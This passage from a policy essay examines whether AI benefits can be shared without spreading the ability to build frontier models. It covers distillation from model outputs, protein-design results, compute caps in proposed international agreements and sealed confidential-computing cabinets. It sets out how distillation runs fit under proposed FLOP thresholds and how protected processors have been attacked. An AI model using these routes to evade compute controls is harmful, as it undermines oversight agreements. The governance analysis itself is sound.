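SimpleFold is also much simpler than AlphaFold 2. It does not search for related proteins or use special components for the geometry of the problem, as AlphaFold 2 does. It does start from an existing model of protein sequences, which has the same role as a base model in language. Apple did not need to query AlphaFold to build SimpleFold, because AlphaFold's predictions were already public.

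The database also gives AlphaFold's confidence in each prediction. *AlphaFold Distillation for Protein Design* (2022) collected 907,578 predicted structures and trained a model to estimate those confidence scores, among other things. The scores are a little like the token probabilities that language-model providers now withhold. A database can't easily withhold them, because biologists need to know which predictions to trust.

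Predicted structures are not a perfect substitute for experimental ones. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse of structure prediction, in which a model predicts a protein's amino acids from the shape of its backbone. They trained four models on experimental structures and again on AlphaFold's predictions for matching proteins. The two sets of structures differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, a fifth of the width of a hydrogen atom. Yet the models recovered 34 to 44 percent of the amino acids when trained on experimental structures and only 17 to 28 percent when trained on predictions. The model that did best with experimental structures did worst with predictions. AlphaFold's structures are too regular, and a model that learns well picks up those regularities. Tan and colleagues partly restored the lost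 accuracy with software that makes the predicted structures more realistic.

A dataset of this size passes on a good deal of the ability that produced it, along with some of its faults. The leak did little harm in this case because predicting protein shapes does not help anyone build a frontier language model, whereas 200 million well-chosen answers about programming would.

Google DeepMind set stricter terms for AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind's request form for the model's weights, *AlphaFold 3*, limits them to non-commercial use and forbids training similar structure-prediction models on the outputs. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier that can be matched to the person who requested it. Users may publish their predictions if they attach a notice of the terms, so the restriction is meant to apply to anyone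 who later receives them. Google DeepMind has a similar rule for AlphaGenome, a service that predicts the effects of genetic variants.

People who don't need the weights can use a website. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* explains that users choose the molecules and may run 30 jobs a day. At that rate, one person would need about 800 years to collect as many structures as Apple used, but 800 people could do it in a year. People who publish their predictions are already building a shared collection, and only the notice would stop someone from training on it.

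### Proteins from general-purpose models

Sharing a few hundred results looks much safer than sharing a few hundred million, and protein design shows how valuable a small number can be. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a new protein that binds to the right target could be a first step towards a drug.

In November 2026, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models had helped design. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the figures. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, then specialised models supplied the amino acids and picked the candidates. Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. Success rates were much higher in a second round, which tested redesigned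 parts of existing antibodies and nanobodies (a smaller relative). In that round, 128 of 182 designs bound in one test and 179 of 272 in the other.

In total, 342 of the 776 proteins worked. If OpenAI gave all 342 to a foreign research institute, the institute could start developing the promising ones the same day, without access to GPT-6.2. But it could hardly train a general protein designer on so few examples, most of which are variations on a handful of antibodies.

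Anthropic has already shared some results without sharing access. In August 2026 it reported that 354 of Claude's 1,320 attempts to design protein binders had worked, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. It published the designs and the laboratory data, and Adaptyv, one of the two companies that tested the proteins, helped release them on an open platform. At the time, Anthropic was blocking protein design for general users of Claude Fable 5 because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon.

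But 354 binders is a large number in this field. By Anthropic's count, the two largest public collections together held about 770, so its campaign added nearly half that number. Developers of specialised protein models are short of tested examples. Designs that failed to bind are useful to them too, because a model that ranks candidates has to learn what doesn't bind. Since every example needs a laboratory experiment, a set of outputs that would be negligible in ordinary text can be useful for training.

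Anthropic also published the instructions it had given Claude, about 30,000 tokens long, and so shared part of the method as well as the 354 designs. The specialised design models that Claude operated were already public. A group with a capable agent of its own could therefore repeat the campaign on new targets, if it could afford the processors. The largest sessions had up to 12,500 processor-hours available, which would cost about $25,000 at $2 an hour. A provider that wanted to share only results would have to leave out the instructions, which would make the work harder for other scientists to check.

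None of these proteins is a medicine yet. Anthropic notes that a strong binder is only the beginning of drug development, and small proteins like these are not a standard type of drug. A scheme that promised countries finished medicines would have to pay for years of further work and clinical trials, which AI has so far done less to shorten.

Software security offers quicker results. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anyone who installs the repaired version is safer, including people in countries that have no access to the model. Publishing the list of flaws before the repairs are ready would be dangerous, so the provider has to choose what form of the result to share as well as which problems to work on. Anthropic says the delay now comes from repairing flaws rather than finding them.

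### Questions that nobody asked in advance

People who receive only finished results can't choose which questions get answered. For example, a chemist who has just invented a protein won't find its structure in the AlphaFold database, because no catalogue lists the protein yet. The chemist needs access to the server to get a prediction.

Somebody also has to decide whose problems come first. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* describes a 2026 expansion to cover complexes, which are groups of proteins that work together. The organisers prioritised proteins that matter for human health. Han, Tsenkov and Venanzi, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, report starting from about 31 million possible complexes and adding those they could predict with high confidence. These choices are sensible, but a plant scientist worried about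 wheat rust would have made different ones. A body that shared all of AI's benefits this way would face the same decision about every disease, crop and industry, and its members would have good reason to argue over who ran it.

Commissions would give recipients back some choice over which problems are worked on. Suppose 150 countries could each submit 20 problems a year and the provider returned checked results. That would be 3,000 results a year, three times the number of examples used to train s1, but they would be scattered across subjects and would not include reasoning traces. Experts could read every request, which they could not do if each ministry sent a million queries. Each country would have to reveal its 20 most important problems but could keep the rest of its business private.

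Commissions don't help with work that nobody can specify in advance. A programmer often doesn't know what to ask next until they've seen the answer to the previous question. Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Hours of use don't measure value, and people who use a programming tool aren't typical of the population. But a worker who spends half the week with a model would get little from a yearly list of finished results. The same goes for teachers, translators and officials drafting regulations.

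This objection is hard to answer because it rests on largely the same evidence as the main premise. If a model lets Anthropic's researchers produce several times as much, it might do something similar for engineers in Kenya or Vietnam, and a country without access would miss all of that gain. The more useful an AI's labour is to people building AI, the more useful it is likely to be to everyone else. Sharing finished results makes most sense for discoveries that are expensive to make but cheap to use. It would be a poor substitute for access in everyday office work, though older or weaker models, which pose less risk, could fill much of that gap.

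### Results that teach people to build AI

A finished result can itself spread capability if it describes a method. Google DeepMind's terms forbid training on AlphaFold 3's outputs, but other developers have still reproduced its architecture, for which they needed a description of the model more than its outputs. Wang and colleagues list Boltz-1, Protenix and Chai-1 as reproductions.

General-purpose AI makes published methods easier to use. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. A recipient with a capable assistant, perhaps an open-weight one, could therefore turn a published method into a working specialised model with fewer experts than before.

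The risk is greatest when the results are about AI itself. The AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' project wrote up every training method as a short paper before testing it, and the project released its code. The papers and code are finished results by any ordinary definition, but readers can learn from them how to train a model. A scheme meant to withhold the ability to build AI would have to exclude training methods and chip designs, even if it released only a few results.

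Some results would be hard to classify. Most of the arithmetic in training a model is multiplication of large tables of numbers, so a proof in pure mathematics that led to a practical, much faster way of multiplying them would make every training run cheaper. A reviewer might not see the connection until somebody else had used it. Medicines are easier to judge, and the provider can supply a medicine without sharing the method used to find it.

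## The case for relying on control of hardware

Anyone who learns a training method from a published result, or collects a million answers from a query service, still needs AI chips to train a model. Advocates of hardware control would therefore worry less about what outputs reveal and make sure that nobody can gather enough chips to train a dangerous model without inspectors knowing.

### Why chips are easier to control than answers

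Very few companies can make AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced ones, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), though the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips. Even so, chips are easier to trace than an archive of model answers, because they draw power and leave sales records, while the archive fits on a disk.

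A copied model also needs chips to run. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a student model with 32 billion weights needs 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If 10 million workers in a country each use 100,000 tokens a day, and a processor performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, the country needs about 7,400 processors running day and night. A single ministry would need only a handful, so a shortage of chips limits how widely a country can use a copy much more than whether it can have one.

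In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, extra chips increasingly work like extra staff, because a country can use them to run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers at once. On this view, a rival that copies an American model still has far fewer chips to run it on.

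AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, relies on control of hardware more heavily than any other proposal discussed here. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that, roughly speaking, everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code, and can run any experiment a researcher can run. If control of chips is good enough to make this openness safe, nobody needs to worry much about distillation.

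### What the proposals say about benefits and leaks

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes banning training runs above a set size everywhere except in one international laboratory. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). At first, the laboratory would give member states finished results, such as medical breakthroughs, after checking that they were safe to release. If its general-purpose systems later proved safe enough, members could deploy those too and share the profits.

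The proposal doesn't mention distillation. This omission hardly matters while the laboratory shares only cures, but it becomes serious once member states deploy its general-purpose models, because customers everywhere could then train their own models on answers from the most capable AI in the world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do discuss how methods could leak. If the laboratory found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, outsiders could apply the technique to the largest models they already had. The laboratory would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

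Miotti has developed the plan further with other co-authors. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the laboratory with a global cap on computing power, so that its researchers can study dangerous systems without competing against anyone. *A Narrow Path* (2024) also combines limits on training with an international laboratory.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote the most detailed draft. It has no central laboratory, because they want everybody to stop. The draft sets three limits:

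- The Strict Threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, above which new training runs are illegal.
- The Strict Post-training Threshold, 10²³ FLOP, which applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- The Monitored Threshold, 10²² FLOP, above which a developer must hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run at the Strict Threshold costs around a million dollars.

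The main benefit is continuity. People could keep using today's models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and member states could buy AI chips, which non-members could not. The article on training has no special rule for distillation, but its definition of a training run covers fine-tuning of any kind, so copying a model this way counts like any other training. Scher and colleagues mention, as an optional measure, that members could stop non-members from using AI models over the internet, which would also cut off their supply of outputs.

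Claire Dennis, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, later led GovAI's work on benefit sharing, which approaches the problem from the recipient's side. It distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. Sharing resources such as computing power is meant to help a country build its own models. Sharing access raises all the difficulties of a query service. Sharing profits reveals nothing about a model, although the recipient can spend the money on chips if it can find a seller. Under strict control of hardware, profits are probably the safest of the three to share.

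### Copying fits under the caps

All these limits depend on an estimate of how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model, but copying one takes far less. The table compares examples from earlier sections with the MIRI draft. The times assume 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. For s1, the table gives the time its developers reported using 16 H100s.

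| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 26 minutes | Free |
| DeepSeek's 32B student, one pass through 800,000 examples | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 15 hours | Free |
| A 32B student, 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 4.5 days | Free |
| The same, with 25,000 tokens per exchange | 7.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Needs approval |
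| Pre-training the 32B student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 years | Banned |

The compute cap stops pre-training, but pre-trained weights have already been published. Most training runs that copy a model's capabilities from its outputs need no permission.

A developer that wanted to avoid the inspectors in the fourth case could use less data. A student model with 32 billion weights can train on 52 billion tokens before it reaches 10²² FLOP. That is more than twice the 20 billion tokens of examples that Nathan Lambert's Olmo 3 project used after pre-training. Since careful selection improves a set of examples, the developer might be able to discard most of a large collection with little loss in the student's performance.

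Memory is a tighter constraint than the number of operations for large students. Training a student of almost 390 billion weights on DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would take too few operations to reach the Monitored Threshold. But the usual way of training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes between them, enough for roughly 80 billion weights. Some methods use less memory, but they reduce speed or quality somewhat. A developer copying a frontier model into a very large student would therefore probably need a declared facility, where inspectors could at least see that training was happening.

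Lowering the limits doesn't look promising. To catch a run like DeepSeek's, the Monitored Threshold would have to fall by more than a factor of ten, to less than 16 chips can do in a day. Catching s1 would mean inspecting jobs as small as seven processor-hours, which would include a large share of ordinary university research.

Copying from model outputs is a smaller problem for the agreement Scher and colleagues propose than for MAGIC. If every country stops training stronger models, copiers can learn only from models that already exist, which spreads today's capabilities without adding to them. A central laboratory that keeps improving its models, and lets people query them, gives copiers a better teacher every year. The cap on training would still slow copiers down, because their base models would all date from before the agreement or come from runs under the limit. The distillation experiments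 also found that a teacher far ahead of its student is often a poor one. But MAGIC would have to rely on restricting queries as well as on the cap.

### How fast a fixed cap wears out

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. Anson Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which puts models tested in different ways on one scale, estimates a reduction of about sixfold each year.

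The difference has a large effect on how long a fixed limit lasts. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If that requirement falls threefold a year, it drops below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 4.2 years; if it falls sixfold, after 2.6. To keep restricting the same abilities, the cap's managers would have to lower it after five years to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at the threefold rate, or 1.3 × 10²⁰ at the sixfold rate. Sixteen H100s can perform 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a little over two hours.

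Training a capable model may also take less compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, gives data on how Anthropic's models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

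Some frontier models exceed a cap of 10²⁴ by less than a factor of 100, which is a smaller margin than it seems.

Kaplan's article is also relevant to what a cap should count. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in scores, and a cap that counted only pretraining would miss it. The MIRI draft counts later training through the separate limit of 10²³ for older models.

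A day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) argued on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that it was bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying computing power. The post singled out Plan A, under which training methods can be published safely only if inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs fewer chips, smaller clusters that nobody watches become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but not necessarily the strongest, and that everything depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Another user thought the main effect would be to make secret projects easier, so that a pause could not last as long. That seems the fairest reading, since the figures imply that a cap would still be useful at first, but for less time.

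A low cap may also last longer than the annual rates suggest, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If a good part of recent progress is like this, developers limited to less than 10²⁴ FLOP will gain less from it than companies at the frontier have.

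To keep up with algorithmic progress, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would lower the threshold over time, while Scher and colleagues would ban most research into better training methods, because otherwise ordinary computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress and also about sudden jumps such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which on its own cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. They think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and inspectors could interview them. But a cap that lasts only if governments also control research depends on more than control of hardware. The hope that countries could let information spread and guard only the chips looks doubtful over a decade or more, unless algorithmic progress slows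 by itself.

### A model in a locked cabinet

Hardware can also protect a model that a supplier sends abroad. A ministry could run the model on a sealed cabinet of processors in its own basement instead of querying a server in California. The cabinet would be designed to let the ministry use the model without copying it, just as a black-box centrifuge is designed to let a country enrich uranium without learning how the machine is built.

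Confidential computing makes this possible. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the processor can decrypt them, inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. Before the supplier sends the key, the processor produces a signed statement of which software it is running, a step called attestation. If the owner has altered the software, the check fails and the supplier withholds the key. Tamper-resistant casing has sensors that erase the keys when someone drills into the cabinet. A thief who opens a well-made cabinet should therefore find only scrambled data, whereas one who cuts open a centrifuge can measure the rotor.

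Security researchers have repeatedly broken protected processors. Some measured tiny changes in power use or timing, and others disturbed the voltage or placed a device between the processor and its memory. These attacks usually require physical access, which the ministry has. It also has time and can hire good engineers. A single success would give it the complete weights, which it could copy as often as it liked.

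Scher and colleagues considered similar technology for monitoring chips. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold up against a capable state that fears being caught, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate appeared. For now, they would rely on inspectors with regular access to the chips. Visits would also help with sealed cabinets, because an attack that takes months is harder to carry out if inspectors check the seals every few weeks.

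Even a perfect cabinet protects only the weights. The answers have to come out in a form the staff can read, and a developer can train a student model on them just as it could on answers sent over the internet. The cabinet also makes this harder for the supplier to detect. The supplier would need to see the questions to recognise someone building a training set, but a government would want a cabinet largely so that no foreign company could read them.

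The supplier could build some of the safeguards into the cabinet, which could hide the model's reasoning, screen requests and enforce a quota, reporting only the totals. Suppose the quota is a billion tokens a year, enough for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Collecting as much text as DeepSeek used for its student models would then take more than four years, but collecting as much as s1 used would take less than two days. The quota would rule out the large campaigns that American companies have complained about, but it would do little to prevent the collection of a small, well-chosen set of examples.

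### Would states accept the supply without the technology?

Nuclear governments have tried for decades to persuade others that imported fuel is reliable. The IAEA owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Donors, including the American investor Warren Buffett, contributed about $150 million to set it up, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A country can buy from this fuel bank at the market price if its normal supply fails in exceptional circumstances and it can't find another seller. The country must have a safeguards agreement, and the agency must have no open questions about its nuclear material, but it does not have to give up the right to enrich.

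Iran is the best-known case of a country that was not satisfied with imports. Russia built Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr, and agreed in 2005 to supply the fuel and take it back after use. Russia also offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, but Iran insisted on enriching at home, despite years of sanctions and, in 2025, the bombing of its enrichment plants. Its officials often cited EURODIF, which never delivered the uranium Iran expected, and that is a fair complaint about foreign supply. But by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent, which no power station needs, so a more reliable supplier would probably not have persuaded it to give up enrichment.

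The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, promised the United States in 2009 that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel, and it has since brought four large reactors into operation. A guaranteed fuel supply seems to work for governments that mainly want electricity and much less well for those that want to keep their options open. The same division is likely in AI between countries that want economic development and those that want self-determination.

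AI suppliers also have a worse record to overcome. The American order of June 2026 cut European agencies off from Claude Mythos 5 for nineteen days. A utility with fuel in its reactor would hardly notice a supply interruption of that length. Anthropic had no dispute with its customers, and no promise in its contracts could have prevented an order from its own government.

An AI counterpart to the fuel bank would have to store the ability to answer questions rather than the answers, since nobody knows the questions yet. It could, for example, consist of sealed cabinets in a neutral country that an international body could switch on under rules fixed in advance. The ministry would prefer a cabinet in its own basement that worked without the supplier's permission, but a cautious supplier would refuse to give up that control. The MIRI draft lists remote switches among the ways to verify how chips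 are used, so that the governments in charge can disable chips whose use they can't check. The same switches could also shut down an ally's hospital system in a trade dispute. The fuel bank avoids this problem because nobody can turn off uranium after delivery.

### Whether dependence is unjust

Some people object to these arrangements even if the supply is reliable. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that countries develop and govern AI amid existing imbalances of power, and that the rivalry between the United States and China shapes who benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that billions of people, mostly in poorer countries, risk missing out. A scheme that shares the benefits but withholds the technology would help those people, but it could make the imbalances of power worse. Recipients would get only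 what the owners chose to give, and they could never bargain hard because they would have no alternative. Indian officials made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they called "nuclear apartheid" because it divides the world into nuclear-weapon states and everyone else.

One reply is that dependence is normal. Most countries import their aircraft and many of their medicines, and few people call that unjust. Dependence seems objectionable when the supplier can stop the supply at will and doesn't have to give reasons. If that is the complaint, fixed rules, several suppliers and an independent body to settle disputes would address much of it without giving anyone the means to build frontier models.

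Defenders of a general halt can add that the powerful countries would give something up too. The MIRI draft would bind American and Chinese companies to the same thresholds as everyone else, and it admits that the United States would lose its lead. This is a better offer than asking others to abstain while the leaders carry on, but it isn't an equal one, because the council that runs the agreement would at first have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. MAGIC offers a broader membership but accepts that security may require excluding most members from the most advanced research.

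The comparison also depends on a country's alternatives. If Malawi or Laos refused the scheme, they would realistically still have to buy from the same companies, at whatever price those companies set and with no guarantee of supply, and they would be no closer to having a frontier model of their own. The case for joining is much weaker for France, Japan or India, which might be able to build one, alone or together. They would be giving up that option for a service that another government has already shown it can switch off.
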